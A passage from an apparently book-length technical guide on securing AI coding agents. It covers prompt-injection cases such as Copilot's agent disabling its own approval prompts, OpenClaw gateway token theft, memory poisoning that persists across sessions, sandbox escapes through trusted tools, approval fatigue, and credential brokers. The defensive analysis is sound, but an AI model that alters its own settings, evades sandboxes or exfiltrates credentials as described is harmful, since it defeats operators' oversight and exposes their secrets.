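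Letting an agent read its logs can be as harmful as letting it write to them. In some of the attacks Niu and colleagues tested, an ordinary request leads the agent to read its own log, which contains credentials. They scored each run from 0 (fully compromised) to 1 (secure). On SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03. A runtime that never writes secrets to its log prevents this kind of leak however the model behaves.

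### Copilot's approval setting

In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent could turn off its own approval prompts. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, written by one of the flaw's discoverers, explains that the agent in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, could create and change project files without asking and saved its edits to disk immediately. One of those files contained the project's editor settings, including an experimental one that could disable every confirmation. An instruction hidden in a source file or bug report could therefore make the agent turn off the prompts and then run commands.

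MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 and classifies it as command injection, which describes the result better than the cause. The boundary between the files the agent works on and the policy that limits its work failed because both were in one directory under one write permission.

The discoverer reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and fixed it in its August security release, but Embrace The Red doesn't describe what the patch changed. Visual Studio Code's release notes, *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), came out in September and describe closely related changes without naming the flaw. The agent now asks before it edits certain files. By default, these include configuration files whose names begin with a dot and anything outside the project. The developers also renamed the setting that approves everything and did not carry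 over old values, so anyone who wanted to keep it on had to turn it on again and would see a prominent warning.

With these changes, the agent can still change its settings through the editing tool, but a person must approve the change first. This is an improvement because a hidden instruction can no longer make the change silently. But the protection now depends on the user reading the approval prompt, and on the agent being unable to write the same file through the terminal tool.

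### OpenClaw's gateway

The second failure didn't involve the model. OpenClaw's background program, the gateway, has a local administration port, and its user manages it from a web page called the Control UI. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the advisory for a flaw that GitLab lists as CVE-2026-25253, explains that this page accepted the gateway's address from the link that opened it, automatically connected to that address and sent the user's stored access token. An attacker could use a malicious link to obtain the token, then change the sandbox and tool policies and run code on the victim's machine.

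Many operators had limited the port to the loopback address, which accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. This did not help, because the browser runs on that machine and acts on links from anywhere. The browser was a confused deputy, using the operator's token on behalf of whoever wrote the link.

Version 2026.1.29 requires the user to confirm a new gateway address before the page connects. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation, but advised people who had visited untrusted sites while using an older version to replace their tokens. In March, the developers also stopped storing tokens permanently in the browser, as Miggo's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* describes. The page now keeps a token in memory for one tab only.

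Both changes make the token harder to steal, but neither reduces what a thief can do with it. OpenClaw could go further by giving the chat page a token that can't change any policy and accepting policy changes only through a separate interface that web pages can't reach.

The model could exploit a related flaw, described in OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026). The gateway tool accepted an address supplied in a tool call without enough restriction and could make the host attempt connections to it. In both cases, the operator did not have sole control over where a management client connected. Setting a fixed address in the operator's configuration would prevent web links and tool calls from changing where the client connects.

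### Removing the route before adding a lock

The most dependable protection is to give the model component, and every command it starts, no route to the interface. The bug-report agent's commands can run in a container with its own network and only the source tree mounted. Inside that container, the loopback address refers to the container itself, so the commands can't reach a port on the maintainer's machine unless someone connects the two. The container control socket is normally a file, so they can't use it unless it is mounted too. This protection still works if the attacker has learned a password. An agent that needs to build containers can ask a separate build service that accepts only build requests.

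When the harness and the agent's commands must share a machine, they can run under separate accounts. The operating system then blocks the agent's account from writing to the operator's files, whichever program it uses. Separate accounts offer less protection when a privileged program will make the change on request. Niu and colleagues tested NemoClaw, which adds user-level process separation between OpenClaw's gateway and its tool executor. Averaged over five models, attacks on memory and configuration succeeded in 53.3% of tasks on NemoClaw, compared with 55.7% on ordinary OpenClaw. The difference may be small because most of these attacks used operations that the gateway permits.

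An interface that has to remain reachable needs a login secret that the model component can't obtain, so the secret must not be in an environment variable, a log or any file that the agent's commands can read. The same applies to a credential broker's own administration port. In Parallax, this matters for approvals as well as settings. The engine serves a web interface on port 3100 by default, and commands that it runs on the host can try to connect to that port. An approval request goes to every connected client, and Fokou specifies that the first response takes effect. A command that managed to log in as a client might therefore be able to approve the agent's next request.

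The policy should be read-only while the agent runs. The runtime can read it once at launch, from a location that no agent process can write to, and offer no call to reload it. A change then takes effect only when the operator restarts the runtime, so the agent must not be able to call restart either. Automatic updates need similar control because they can change code long after someone approved it, as in Plugin4Shell.

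Offering fewer settings also prevents some attacks. SeClaw's gateway accepts a narrower range of settings than OpenClaw's, and Niu and colleagues found that this alone made 6 of their 10 configuration-tampering attacks impossible. The operator loses some flexibility, but there is no need to detect attacks on settings the gateway doesn't accept.

Companies can set policy centrally instead of leaving it to individual projects. According to GitHub (2026), administrators can deliver Copilot's settings through the device-management systems built into Windows and macOS, or through a managed file on computers not enrolled in one. The file gives the same protection only if neither the agent nor the commands it runs can write to it.

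### Parallax's protected files

The last protection is a check compiled into the executor's own program. It is useful when the executor needs broad rights and could otherwise overwrite the policy on the agent's behalf. Fokou calls the goal "validator immutability", meaning that the reasoning system cannot read, change or interfere with the component that checks it. In Parallax, a compiled layer that no setting can turn off examines each proposed action before the written rules are applied.

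| Files | Protection |
|---|---|
| SOUL, IDENTITY, TOOLS, BOOT | The agent can read them but not write them |
| AGENTS, HEARTBEAT | The second language model must approve a write |
| MEMORY, USER | A write must pass at least the pattern matcher and classifier |
| Main configuration, canary token, audit log, database | The agent can neither read nor write them |

The canary token is a secret string that the second language model must repeat when it judges an action. If the reply lacks the string, Parallax blocks the action, on the assumption that text inside it has interfered with the judgment. An attacker who could read the token could include it in such text, so Parallax blocks reading as well as writing.

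The audit log has an additional protection. Each entry *eᵢ* comes with a hash that also covers the previous hash:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*).

Changing an old entry breaks every later link. But an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the links, so the operator should regularly copy the newest hash to another machine.

The protected list doesn't include the policy file that contains Shield's written rules. Fokou says an attacker would have to bypass the compiled layer to change that file, which implies protection that the list doesn't show. After tests exposed gaps, Fokou added a written rule that denies access to Parallax's internal directory. If this rule protects the policy file, it is stored in the same file it protects. It works while it is in place, but an operator editing the policy could delete it by accident. A compiled entry for the policy file would avoid this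 risk.

The compiled layer and the written policy can also disagree. Fokou's sample policy sends edits to the SOUL file to the second language model for a decision, while the compiled layer blocks them outright. The compiled layer runs first, so its block applies. Someone who reads only the policy would wrongly think that the second model could approve these edits.

The layer resolves links, ignores letter case, and looks for the files that a shell command would write. Like Shield's tiers, it doesn't inspect a script's contents, so a script that the unsandboxed engine runs could write directly to the main configuration file. Validator immutability in Parallax therefore holds for the actions the agent proposes, but not for the commands those actions start. NVIDIA recommends operating-system restrictions because they cover every process in the sandbox.

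### The cost of writable memory

Parallax lets the agent write to its memory after a check. This helps the bug-report agent, which works better if it remembers that a certain test fails on Tuesdays or that the parser has two maintainers. With read-only memory, someone would have to supply these facts again in every session.

Memory doesn't add to the model component's authority as long as only the model reads it. The design already assumes that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, so a false memory can't make that worse within one session. But with memory, a malicious bug report that would have affected only one session can affect every later one, including a session in which the maintainer has given the agent access to private files.

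Niu and colleagues measured how often this kind of attack works. In 60 tasks, an attacker tried to plant something in the agent's memory or configuration, and the researchers checked whether it survived a restart and influenced a later, harmless conversation. On OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded in 10% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 78.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex. SeClaw audits memory and can restore an earlier snapshot, but this lowered the success rate of the memory attacks by only about one percentage point. Harmful memories are difficult to recognize when they are written, because an instruction like "Always use the backup server" could be a useful note or the first step in a theft.

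A better approach is to limit which sessions load a memory. The host can label notes from sessions that read public bug reports and load them only in sessions with the same permissions. The agent still learns about the project, and a planted note can't reach the maintainer's private work unless a person copies it there.

Instruction files need stricter treatment because several programs may read them. Since version 1.104, Visual Studio Code has automatically given its agent the contents of `AGENTS.md` in the project's main directory. If the bug-report agent can edit this file, it can instruct the maintainer's editor agent, which may have far more authority. Fokou cites a documented case in which a hijacked Copilot wrote malicious instructions into Claude Code's configuration files. Instruction files belong with the configuration, and the agent should be able to read them but not write to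 them.

### When trusted software acts on the agent's files

The same problem arises with programs that have no language model, such as the many tools on developers' machines that read project files and act on them automatically. An editor extension looks for installed interpreters, a Git integration scans the repository, and a task runner starts the commands it finds in a project file. These programs usually run outside the agent's sandbox and with the developer's authority.

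Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven ways across the sandbox boundary in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Karliner cited these case studies in support of a wider boundary. In four of the seven, the agent's own process broke no rule. The agent wrote a project file that it was allowed to write, and trusted software outside the sandbox later ran a program because of that file.

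The other three had different causes. A container service on the developer's machine accepted requests from sandboxed agents and could do things the agents could not. Codex treated a Git command as safe because of its name, although its arguments could change what it did. Antigravity's sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list was incomplete.

Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven flaws as fixed. Google considered the two in Antigravity difficult to exploit and lowered their priority, because an attacker would need to deceive the user or have the user trust a repository containing hidden instructions. That is a reasonable way to rank bugs, but the second condition is weak protection for agents whose job is to read material from strangers. Pillar Security, which did the research, sells a product that monitors these handovers between programs, but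 the vendors' fixes and Google's acceptance of the reports support the technical findings.

Elad Meged of Novee Security found a similar weakness between the stages of automated workflows. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that Codex workflows can share a working directory, and a later stage may trust what an earlier one wrote there. The sandbox protects only the paths on a list, so any path missing from the list is unprotected. Meged recommends that programs recheck whether to trust something when they use it, because an earlier decision may not hold in the new setting.

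NVIDIA advises blocking the agent from writing to any configuration file, including those inside the project, even if the user approves the write through the editor. It says only the user should change these files, by editing them directly. This would have stopped the attack on Copilot's settings and several of the attacks that Cohen and colleagues found.

The rule is hard to apply completely because nobody has a full list of the files that programs treat as configuration. One of the flaws in Cursor arose because Git's internal files can be in a directory with an unusual name, which the sandbox's path rules did not recognize. An operator can instead let the bug-report agent write only to the source and test directories. This protects any configuration file outside those directories, even one that nobody thought of.

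The maintainer can also keep trusted software away from the agent's working copy. The agent edits a clone inside its container, and a separate component extracts the changes as a patch. This component rejects changes outside the permitted directories and applies the rest to a clean copy, the only copy the maintainer's editor opens. Any hidden Git settings or altered interpreters stay in the container. The source code and tests in the patch could still be malicious, so the maintainer should run them in a sandbox too, as with a patch from a stranger.

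### Proposing a change without making it

An agent sometimes legitimately needs different settings. Suppose the project's tests begin downloading data from a new server, and the bug-report agent's network policy blocks the connection. If the agent has no way to request a change, the maintainer may eventually give it general network access to avoid further interruptions. A safe process lets the agent propose the change but leaves another component to decide whether to approve it and to apply it if approved.

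1. The agent submits a proposal containing the setting, the new value and a reason. Submitting it has no other effect.
2. A component outside the agent's reach applies the proposal to a copy of the configuration and works out the exact difference.
3. The host's policy rejects changes that no agent may propose, such as turning off approvals or weakening the sandbox. It can accept harmless changes automatically and send the rest to a person.
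4. The person sees the difference on a screen that the agent can't alter, with a plain statement of its effect, such as "the agent's tests will be able to connect to this server".
5. A separate component applies the approved change, records it and puts it into effect at the next session.

The second step prevents the agent from describing one change and submitting another. The agent's reason for the change may help the reviewer, but an attacker could have written it, so the screen should show it separately from the diff. The screen should also reveal invisible characters. Embrace The Red demonstrated an attack on Copilot using instructions invisible to a person reading the file, although it worked less reliably than the visible version.

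The approval should apply to one starting configuration *c* and one result *c*′. The last component makes the change only if

*H*(current) = *H*(*c*)  and  *H*(proposed) = *H*(*c*′).

The first condition covers changes that are safe separately but dangerous together. A reviewer might approve a new server because the agent can't read private files, while a colleague approves access to private files because the agent has no outside connection. Once one change takes effect, the configuration no longer matches the one the other reviewer saw, so that reviewer has to look again. The second condition stops anyone from replacing the proposal after approval, the problem Jing found with scripts.

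Automatic acceptance is safest for changes that only take permissions away. If *P*(*c*) is the set of actions that configuration *c* permits without asking, the host can test whether

*P*(*c*′) ⊆ *P*(*c*).

The test has to compare the actions permitted before and after a change, rather than the wording, because deleting a line can remove either a permission or a prohibition. A program can make this comparison exactly for simple lists of servers and directories. If the policy language is too complicated for that, a person should decide. A person should also decide on changes to logging and updates, which can weaken security without permitting any new action.

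NVIDIA's rule is stricter than this route because it requires the user to make the change by hand. One good reason for this is that an agent that can submit proposals can submit many, choose when to submit them and write a persuasive reason for each. Typing the change also makes the user think about it, at least briefly. But people make mistakes when they copy long settings by hand, and they may just paste whatever the agent suggests in the chat. The best compromise is probably to keep NVIDIA's rule for approvals, the sandbox and anything that starts code, and to accept proposals for narrow additions such as one server or one directory. Karliner made a similar distinction in SC Media, writing that a model can't gain permission for an action by judging that it would help with its task.

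### Approval fatigue

Whenever an action needs a person's approval, that person may approve it without checking it. NVIDIA warns that developers who must approve many actions may get used to approving them without reading, though it gives no figures. Visual Studio Code's developers found users turning on automatic approval for everything without thinking enough about the consequences. Some of them wrongly believed they had to do this to approve terminal commands automatically.

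An attacker can exploit this by sending repeated requests, for example through prompt injections. If a reviewer mistakenly approves one malicious request in fifty, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of approving at least one of 35 is about 51%. Reviewers probably make more mistakes as they tire. For this reason, Parallax limits how many approval requests can reach the user. An attacker who uses up the allowance can also block legitimate requests, but delaying a bug fix usually does less harm than letting a key be stolen.

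GitHub (2026) describes an experimental feature that adds an AI-generated risk level and short explanation to requests to run terminal commands. This could help a user notice one dangerous command among twenty ordinary ones. But an attacker could word a command so that the model rates it as low risk, which would give the user a reason not to read it. The label is safer if it can only add warnings and the request still shows the command.

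Approval prompts that offer to remember the answer need particular care. In Visual Studio Code's chat window, a user can add a rule that approves similar commands in future. The user makes this lasting policy change when the interruption is most annoying. NVIDIA considers such approvals inadequate for actions that break the sandbox's normal limits and recommends asking every time. Fokou discusses policies that learn from a user's past approvals, but warns that an attacker could train them with a series of harmless requests.

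The most effective remedy is to ask for approval less often. The bug-report agent can edit source files and run tests in its sandbox without approval, because a mistake there can't reach the configuration or the keys. The host's policy can reject forbidden changes without showing them to anyone. The maintainer can review the remaining proposals once a day, away from the task that produced them. If the maintainer rejects a proposal as malicious, the host should end the session that sent it and discard that session's other proposals, so the attacker can't try again with a more convincing reason.

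## Credential brokers

The boundaries described so far limit what an attacker can do through the runtime, but an attacker who can read a secret no longer needs the runtime. Most of the secrets that agents use are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. If the bug-report agent's pull-request token leaks, the attacker can use it from any computer, without the executor checking the requests or the runtime logging them. Even an attacker who stays inside the company's network is hard to spot because, as *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) notes, requests made with a company's own key look exactly like legitimate traffic.

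An environment variable does little to hide a secret, because a program normally passes its environment to every program it starts. The token therefore reaches the project's tests and the installation script of every package the agent adds. A secret in the prompt spreads further, because the harness sends it to the model provider with each call and usually saves it in the session history. Filtering the model's output is a weak remedy. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that a model can transform or paraphrase a credential as well as copy it, so a filter that looks for the exact token would miss one written backwards.

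A credential broker, such as the vault and proxy in Anthropic's Managed Agents, keeps the secret away from the agent. Depending on the broker, the agent instead gets a worthless placeholder, a token that soon expires, or a handle for a few named operations.

### One pull request through a substituting proxy

A substituting proxy sits between the agent and outside services and puts real credentials into requests as they leave. Agent Vault, an open-source broker from the secrets-management company Infisical, and OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, both work this way. When the bug-report agent finishes a patch and tries to open a pull request, a well-configured proxy handles the outgoing request in six steps.

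1. The agent's environment has a variable named `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but it contains only a random placeholder. The agent's program puts the placeholder in the request's authorization header, as it would with a real token.
2. The program asks the proxy for a connection to `api.github.com` and identifies itself with a session token. The sandbox's network rules block every other way out.
3. The proxy answers in GitHub's place, using a certificate that the operator has told the sandbox to trust. It can now read the request.
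4. The proxy checks that this agent may use this token at this host. It also checks the method and path, so the agent can create a pull request in one repository but can't delete the repository.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub, verifies GitHub's certificate and sends the request.
6. The proxy removes any copy of the token from GitHub's reply and passes the rest to the agent.

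The two products cover these steps unevenly. According to Infisical's *Agent Vault*, the proxy matches the destination host against a list of services, strips any credential the agent attached and adds the right one. At launch, Infisical postponed finer checks on request contents. NVIDIA's *Providers* describes a proxy that resolves placeholders in headers, query parameters and URL paths. That proxy doesn't modify response content, so it omits the sixth step.

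A proxy that swaps placeholders for real credentials must do so only in specific parts of a request. A pull request's description is part of the request body, so if the proxy replaced placeholders there, an attacker could have the agent write the placeholder in the description, and GitHub would publish the real token. Infisical's Agent Proxy lets the operator choose which parts of a request to search, and Infisical warns that "Scoping is the security boundary". OpenShell normally doesn't rewrite bodies, but NVIDIA turns on body rewriting for Tavily, a search service that takes its key in a body field. For such a service, it is safe to replace the placeholder only in that field. The proxy must also check the destination before making the swap. If it put the GitHub token into requests to any permitted host, an attacker who could read requests sent to one of those hosts could get the token.

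Infisical's *Agent Proxy* introduced the product of the same name in July 2026 as the commercial successor to Agent Vault, which had come out in April. Infisical has since deprecated Agent Proxy and sends new users back to Agent Vault. Agent Proxy's documentation still shows how such a proxy works.

The agent keeps one real credential, the token that identifies it to the proxy. Infisical's *Security & Architecture* explains that an attacker who copies this token can't use it to read any secret, but can route requests through the services the agent could already use. The proxy's port should therefore accept connections only from the machines that run agents.

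### A proxy setting that the agent can ignore

Programs usually find the proxy through the `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable. Most common tools use it, but nothing forces them to. The agent can unset the variable, as Infisical acknowledges, or write a few lines of Python that connect directly.

If the agent bypasses the proxy, the attacker can steal data but doesn't get the GitHub token, since GitHub rejects the placeholder. The agent could send private source code to any server, or push it to the attacker's own GitHub repository using a token the attacker included in the bug report. Agent Vault prevents the second attack at the services it brokers by stripping the agent's credentials, but only for traffic that passes through it.

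The network has to force agents' requests through the broker. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, draws this lesson from products that control companies' access to cloud services, where blocking direct connections proved stronger than voluntary routing. Hartman suggests firewall rules, local proxies that intercept outgoing traffic, or name-lookup settings that direct a service's name to the broker. Name-lookup settings are too weak to use alone, because a program can connect to a numeric address without looking up a name. Hartman concedes that shared development machines without container isolation remain exposed.

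Forcing traffic through a proxy also achieves little if the proxy forwards everything. By default, Agent Proxy forwards requests for unlisted hosts without credentials, which suits an agent that reads documentation and downloads packages, but an operator can set it to reject them. OpenShell blocks unlisted destinations by default, and NVIDIA says its rules can also limit access to a destination to a particular program. An attacker who chooses that program's arguments can still reach the destination through it, so the rule works best for programs that do only one thing.

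The operator can test the route by unsetting the variable inside the sandbox and trying to reach an outside address, which should fail. A second test should look for leftover copies of the secret, because OpenShell can create its record by copying a key from the maintainer's shell environment, which leaves the original in place. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which uses OpenShell, searches the live sandbox for the raw web-search key during set-up and doesn't report the sandbox as ready if it finds the key. Unlike Parallax's reading probe, this check looks for the secret that the boundary is meant to hide.

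### Short-lived tokens and the CB4A draft

CB4A recommends giving the agent a real but short-lived token with narrow permissions. The broker uses the stored credential to obtain this token from the service, and the agent then calls the service directly rather than through a proxy. For services that can't issue such tokens, CB4A falls back on a proxy. The last resort, which the draft discourages, is to give the agent the long-lived credential and revoke it afterwards.

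CB4A is a draft that Hartman submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no standing as a standard, and no working group there has adopted it. The first version is dated 29 March 2026 and expired on 30 September, and no second version seems to have appeared. Every such draft expires after six months unless its author renews it, so the expiry doesn't reflect a judgment of the design. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026), a later proposal for agents, is also an individual submission.

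The draft divides the broker into a policy decision point, which approves or rejects requests without access to credentials, and a credential delivery point, which holds that access but issues a token only after receiving an approval signed by the policy decision point. When the bug-report agent wants to open a pull request, it sends a signed request that names the service, the action, the repository and the time it needs. The policy decision point checks the agent's identity, the requested permissions and the agent's past behaviour. It can approve a low-risk request immediately, ask a person, or require that person to confirm with a physical security key or similar device. The credential delivery point then obtains a GitHub token for that repository, erases the stored credential from its memory and passes the token to the agent.

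This division gives only partial protection. An attacker who took over the policy component would get no stored credentials, but could sign approvals for an agent that the attacker also controlled. An attacker who took over the delivery component wouldn't need approvals, because that component fetches the stored credentials itself. Hartman rates this case as critical. The main benefit, similar to that of OpenSSH's split, is that the component that parses requests from a hostile agent holds no secrets.

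Each request also contains the agent's reason for making it, which the policy component must ignore. But a person decides on riskier requests and, under the draft, that person sees the agent's reason. A persuasive reason could therefore help the agent with those requests, although Hartman concludes that an agent gains nothing by writing one.

In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes an agent that reads server metrics from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, creates tickets and sends chat messages. The agent requests a token for each action just before it acts. Hartman argues that if a prompt injection succeeds while the agent holds only the metrics token, the attacker has a read-only token that expires in under a minute and can't reach the other three services. But an attacker who controls the agent's output can make it request the other tokens, and the policy would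 probably approve those requests because they are part of the agent's normal work. Hartman's argument applies to an attacker who copies a token and has no further influence over the agent.

Short token lifetimes mainly limit how long the harm continues. Once the attacker loses control of the agent, the last stolen token stops working within one token lifetime, whereas a long-lived key works until someone notices the theft and revokes it. Services don't always offer lifetimes as short as Hartman's example. Amazon's standard operation for temporary access issues tokens that last at least 15 minutes, so a 60-second limit requires an extra rule in the token's policy. GitHub's equivalent tokens last an hour unless someone revokes them sooner.

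HashiCorp has taken the idea further in Vault, its secret store, where an agent's access token can exist for only a single request. This protects access to Vault itself, but if the request returns a stored API key, that key remains valid after the token expires.

CB4A also uses a method called DPoP, which is meant to make stolen tokens useless. The agent creates a temporary key pair, the broker ties the token to the public key, and the agent signs each request with the private key. A thief with only the token can't produce the signature. The method fails if the thief copies both the token and the private key from the agent's memory, and it requires the service to check signatures. If the service doesn't, CB4A puts a proxy in front of it to check the signature and insert the real credential, so the agent again depends on a proxy.

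### Typed operations in CapSeal

In CapSeal, the agent asks a local broker for permission to perform one kind of action and receives a handle if the policy allows it. The agent then submits the handle with the contents of the action, and the broker carries out the action without giving the agent a token or a general route to a service.

For the bug-report agent, the operation could be "open a pull request". The capability fixes the method, the host and the repository's path. The agent supplies a branch, a title and a description, and the broker checks them against a schema of permitted fields and types. The broker also rejects any authorization header from the agent. It uses the token only after these checks, and it removes credentials from the response. The handle works only in the session the broker issued it for. Every call includes a sequence number, a one-time random value and the time,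 so an attacker can't replay an old call.

CapSeal also runs remote commands over SSH. Developers often forward an SSH agent, a program that uses a private key without revealing it, but anyone who can reach the forwarded connection can log in to any machine that accepts the key. In Jin and colleagues' design, the broker runs the command instead and limits the host, user, arguments and output size. The broker also compares the remote machine's identity key with an expected value. In the published example, that value is `ssh-ed25519`, the name of a key type that many machines use, so the field would need a complete key to identify a particular machine.

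The agent's request proposes these limits, including the secret, the host and whether a person must approve. This is safe only if the policy already restricts each secret to its permitted destinations. Otherwise, an attacker could request permission to send the GitHub token to a hostile server, and the broker would allow it because the attacker had set the limits. Wassette has a similar problem when the model grants permissions to its own tools.

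Even with a sound policy, an attacker who controls the agent can open misleading pull requests until the quota runs out. The attacker can also put private source code in a pull request's description, since a schema restricts the form of a text field but not its meaning.

An operation can enforce less than its name suggests. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a gateway where an agent submits a plan for changing cloud servers and a short-lived program applies it. The policy rejects plans whose file names end in `-destroy.plan`, so this rule wouldn't stop a destructive plan with a different name. The policy also checks the plan's hash, but the sample program applies whatever is in a fixed directory. InfoQ calls the code a demonstration and acknowledges that nothing ties the hash to what runs. Jing closed this gap for scripts.

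| Form of broker | What the agent holds | What an attacker who controls the agent can still do | Main practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting proxy | A placeholder and a token for the proxy | Send any request that the proxy's rules allow | The proxy must read encrypted traffic |
| Short-lived tokens | A real token with narrow permissions | Use the token outside the runtime until it expires, unless the service checks a key binding, and request more | The service must issue suitable tokens |
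| Typed operations | A handle for one kind of action | Perform permitted actions with harmful contents | Someone must write and maintain each operation |

An operator can combine these approaches. The bug-report agent needs to write to GitHub in only a few ways, so typed operations suit it. The broker can carry them out with a short-lived token that the agent never receives. An agent that calls dozens of services in unpredictable ways would need a proxy for most of them.

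### Brokers as confused deputies

A broker adds its own authority to a request that someone else wrote, which puts it in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It could mistakenly use one person's credential for another person's request. Agentgateway, a proxy that follows CB4A's proxy model, guards against this by storing each user's GitHub token under that user's identity. In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta explains that a user first approves access in a browser, and the gateway then adds that user's token to later requests. Sharing one identity among agents with different jobs weakens this protection, because the identity then needs every permission that any of them uses.

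A broker can also supply a valid credential for a harmful request. If instructions in a bug report lead the agent to fetch files from a private repository, the proxy receives a valid request from the right agent for a permitted host, with no sign that a stranger prompted it. Hartman recommends monitoring for requests that don't fit the agent's task, but this catches only unusual ones. It is safer to deny access to private repositories in any session that reads public reports and can publish text.

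Broad tokens make every gap in the broker's rules more serious. If the maintainer gives the broker a personal token for all repositories, a rule that checks only the host lets the agent change all of them. Narrowing the token at GitHub provides protection that doesn't depend on the broker, but GitHub's permissions are fairly coarse. The permission to write to a repository's contents, which the agent needs to push a branch, also lets it merge a pull request unless the repository's rules forbid this.

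The broker can recognize an ordinary merge request by its path and refuse it. GitHub's GraphQL interface is harder to control because all reads and changes go to one address, so the broker would have to parse each request body to tell them apart. For this agent, the maintainer should block that address and protect the main branch at GitHub.

### Secrets in responses and encrypted traffic

Some services repeat part of a request in their replies. OpenShell doesn't alter responses, so the agent would receive the real credential if a reply repeated the part where OpenShell inserted it. Telegram, for example, requires the credential in the URL path, so an error page that quoted the URL would expose it.

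CapSeal cleans responses, but a filter that searches for the known token can miss an encoded copy. It also can't recognize a new credential that the broker has never stored, and many services let an authenticated user create additional tokens, which they return in the reply. An attacker might not need the reply, since the agent could add the attacker's public key to a repository's list of accepted keys. The broker should therefore refuse calls that create credentials or grant access. With typed operations, it can also return only the fields the agent needs, such as the number of the new pull request.

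A proxy that reads encrypted traffic has a private key that must be protected, because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to a machine that trusts the proxy's certificates. An operator should therefore set up the sandbox, but not the maintainer's whole computer, to trust those certificates. Agent Proxy limits the damage from a stolen proxy key by keeping the root key on Infisical's server and giving each proxy a signing certificate that lasts seven days. The proxy must also verify the outside service's certificate, because the agent can no longer check it.

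Interception also has practical limits. A program that accepts only one specific certificate for a service will reject the proxy's certificate. In OpenShell, an operator can leave such a connection encrypted from end to end, but the placeholder then reaches the service unchanged and the call fails. Database connections and Git over SSH need a different broker because they don't use HTTPS. Infisical's argument that every kind of tool call eventually becomes an HTTPS request is true for most web services, but not for these connections.

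### One service holding every secret

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies use to send requests to model providers and that holds keys for dozens of them. According to Hartman, the attackers put a credential stealer into published versions of the package, and the stealer collected model keys, cloud credentials and database passwords from machines that ran those versions. Hartman cites an estimate of about 500,000 affected corporate identities. The attack didn't need prompt injection, so a broker's code needs to be controlled as strictly as the code of the agent's runtime.

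Concentrating secrets in a broker can still reduce the expected loss. Suppose that in a given year, each of *N* agents loses its one key with probability *p*, while a broker would lose all *N* keys with probability *q*. The expected losses are *Np* and *Nq* keys, so the broker loses fewer keys on average whenever *q* is less than *p*. This seems likely if the agents read text from strangers and the broker doesn't. But an organization may reasonably care more about the risk of losing every key at once than about the average loss.

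Designers can limit how much one break-in exposes. CB4A erases each stored credential after use, whereas Agent Proxy keeps the credentials of active agents in memory for speed. Its built-in role can also read every secret in a project, although an operator can replace it with a narrower one. Posta acknowledges that agentgateway's database of user tokens is a high-value target, and describes a commercial version that encrypts the tokens and requires a separate component to authorize each decryption. Running a separate broker for each team is simpler and limits the loss even if an attacker takes full control of one.

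Bhinder warns that ordinary bugs in a broker can leak a key, insert the wrong one or let requests through when a check fails. Bhinder's company, TRM Labs, used Claude Opus 4.8 to write code that lets Agent Vault read secrets from HashiCorp's Vault. Other agents reviewed the code and found that the program never checked its own login token at start-up, so a bad token would have caused a silent failure later. Hartman requires CB4A to stop issuing credentials if its policy component, vault or log is unavailable. An outage in any of these stops every agent that needs a new token, so operators will feel pressure to add a bypass. CB4A allows an emergency bypass only if two people authorize it, and the bypass expires after 30 minutes by default.

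### The broker's administration interface

Anyone who can change a broker's settings can usually obtain its secrets, even without permission to read them, so an arrow to "edit destination" in the reachability graph is as dangerous as an arrow to "read key". In Agent Proxy, the "Proxy" permission lets an agent use a service's secret, and the "Edit" permission lets it change which hosts may receive that secret. An agent with both could point the GitHub entry to an attacker's server and send a request. The proxy would insert the real token into the request and forward it to that server. By default, the proxy picks up such changes within 60 seconds.

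An attacker who can add an automatic approval, turn off response filtering or replace the broker's program can also get at the secrets. The broker's administration port therefore has to be as inaccessible to the agent and its commands as the runtime's own management interfaces. OpenShell's normal operation offers some protection, because a user can't attach another credential to a running sandbox and has to create a new sandbox instead.

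Hartman says that CB4A has the same trust model on one home computer as in a large company. This is true only if the broker runs under a different account from the agent. Infisical recommends putting the proxy on a different machine.

### The key for the model provider

The agent can't start work without access to a model, so it is easy to leave the model provider's key in the sandbox even after moving every other secret to a broker. In seal, the host avoids this by calling the model for the enclosed loop. Other products use a proxy to similar effect. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the host that overwrites the authorization header, so the sandbox holds only a dummy value. In OpenShell, the agent sends model requests to a local address, `inference.local`. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level*, a router outside the sandbox removes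 any credentials in the request and adds the real key.

Removing any credentials the agent supplies is as important as adding the right ones. The network rules have to permit traffic to the model provider, where an attacker can also have an account. If the proxy accepted a key from the agent, an attacker could file a bug report containing their own key and instructions to upload private files to their account. The network rules would allow the upload because it goes to an approved host. If the proxy replaces the key, the files can go only to the operator's account.

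An attacker who controls the agent can still spend the operator's money on model calls. Jin and colleagues' example of a CapSeal web capability covers this kind of call and restricts it to one method, one address and a fixed request form. CapSeal can also limit the number of calls, but a call with a very long prompt can cost far more than one with a short prompt. The operator should therefore also limit request size, the choice of models and total spending. If each agent has its own provider key inside the broker, the operator can cap or revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

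## Signing services

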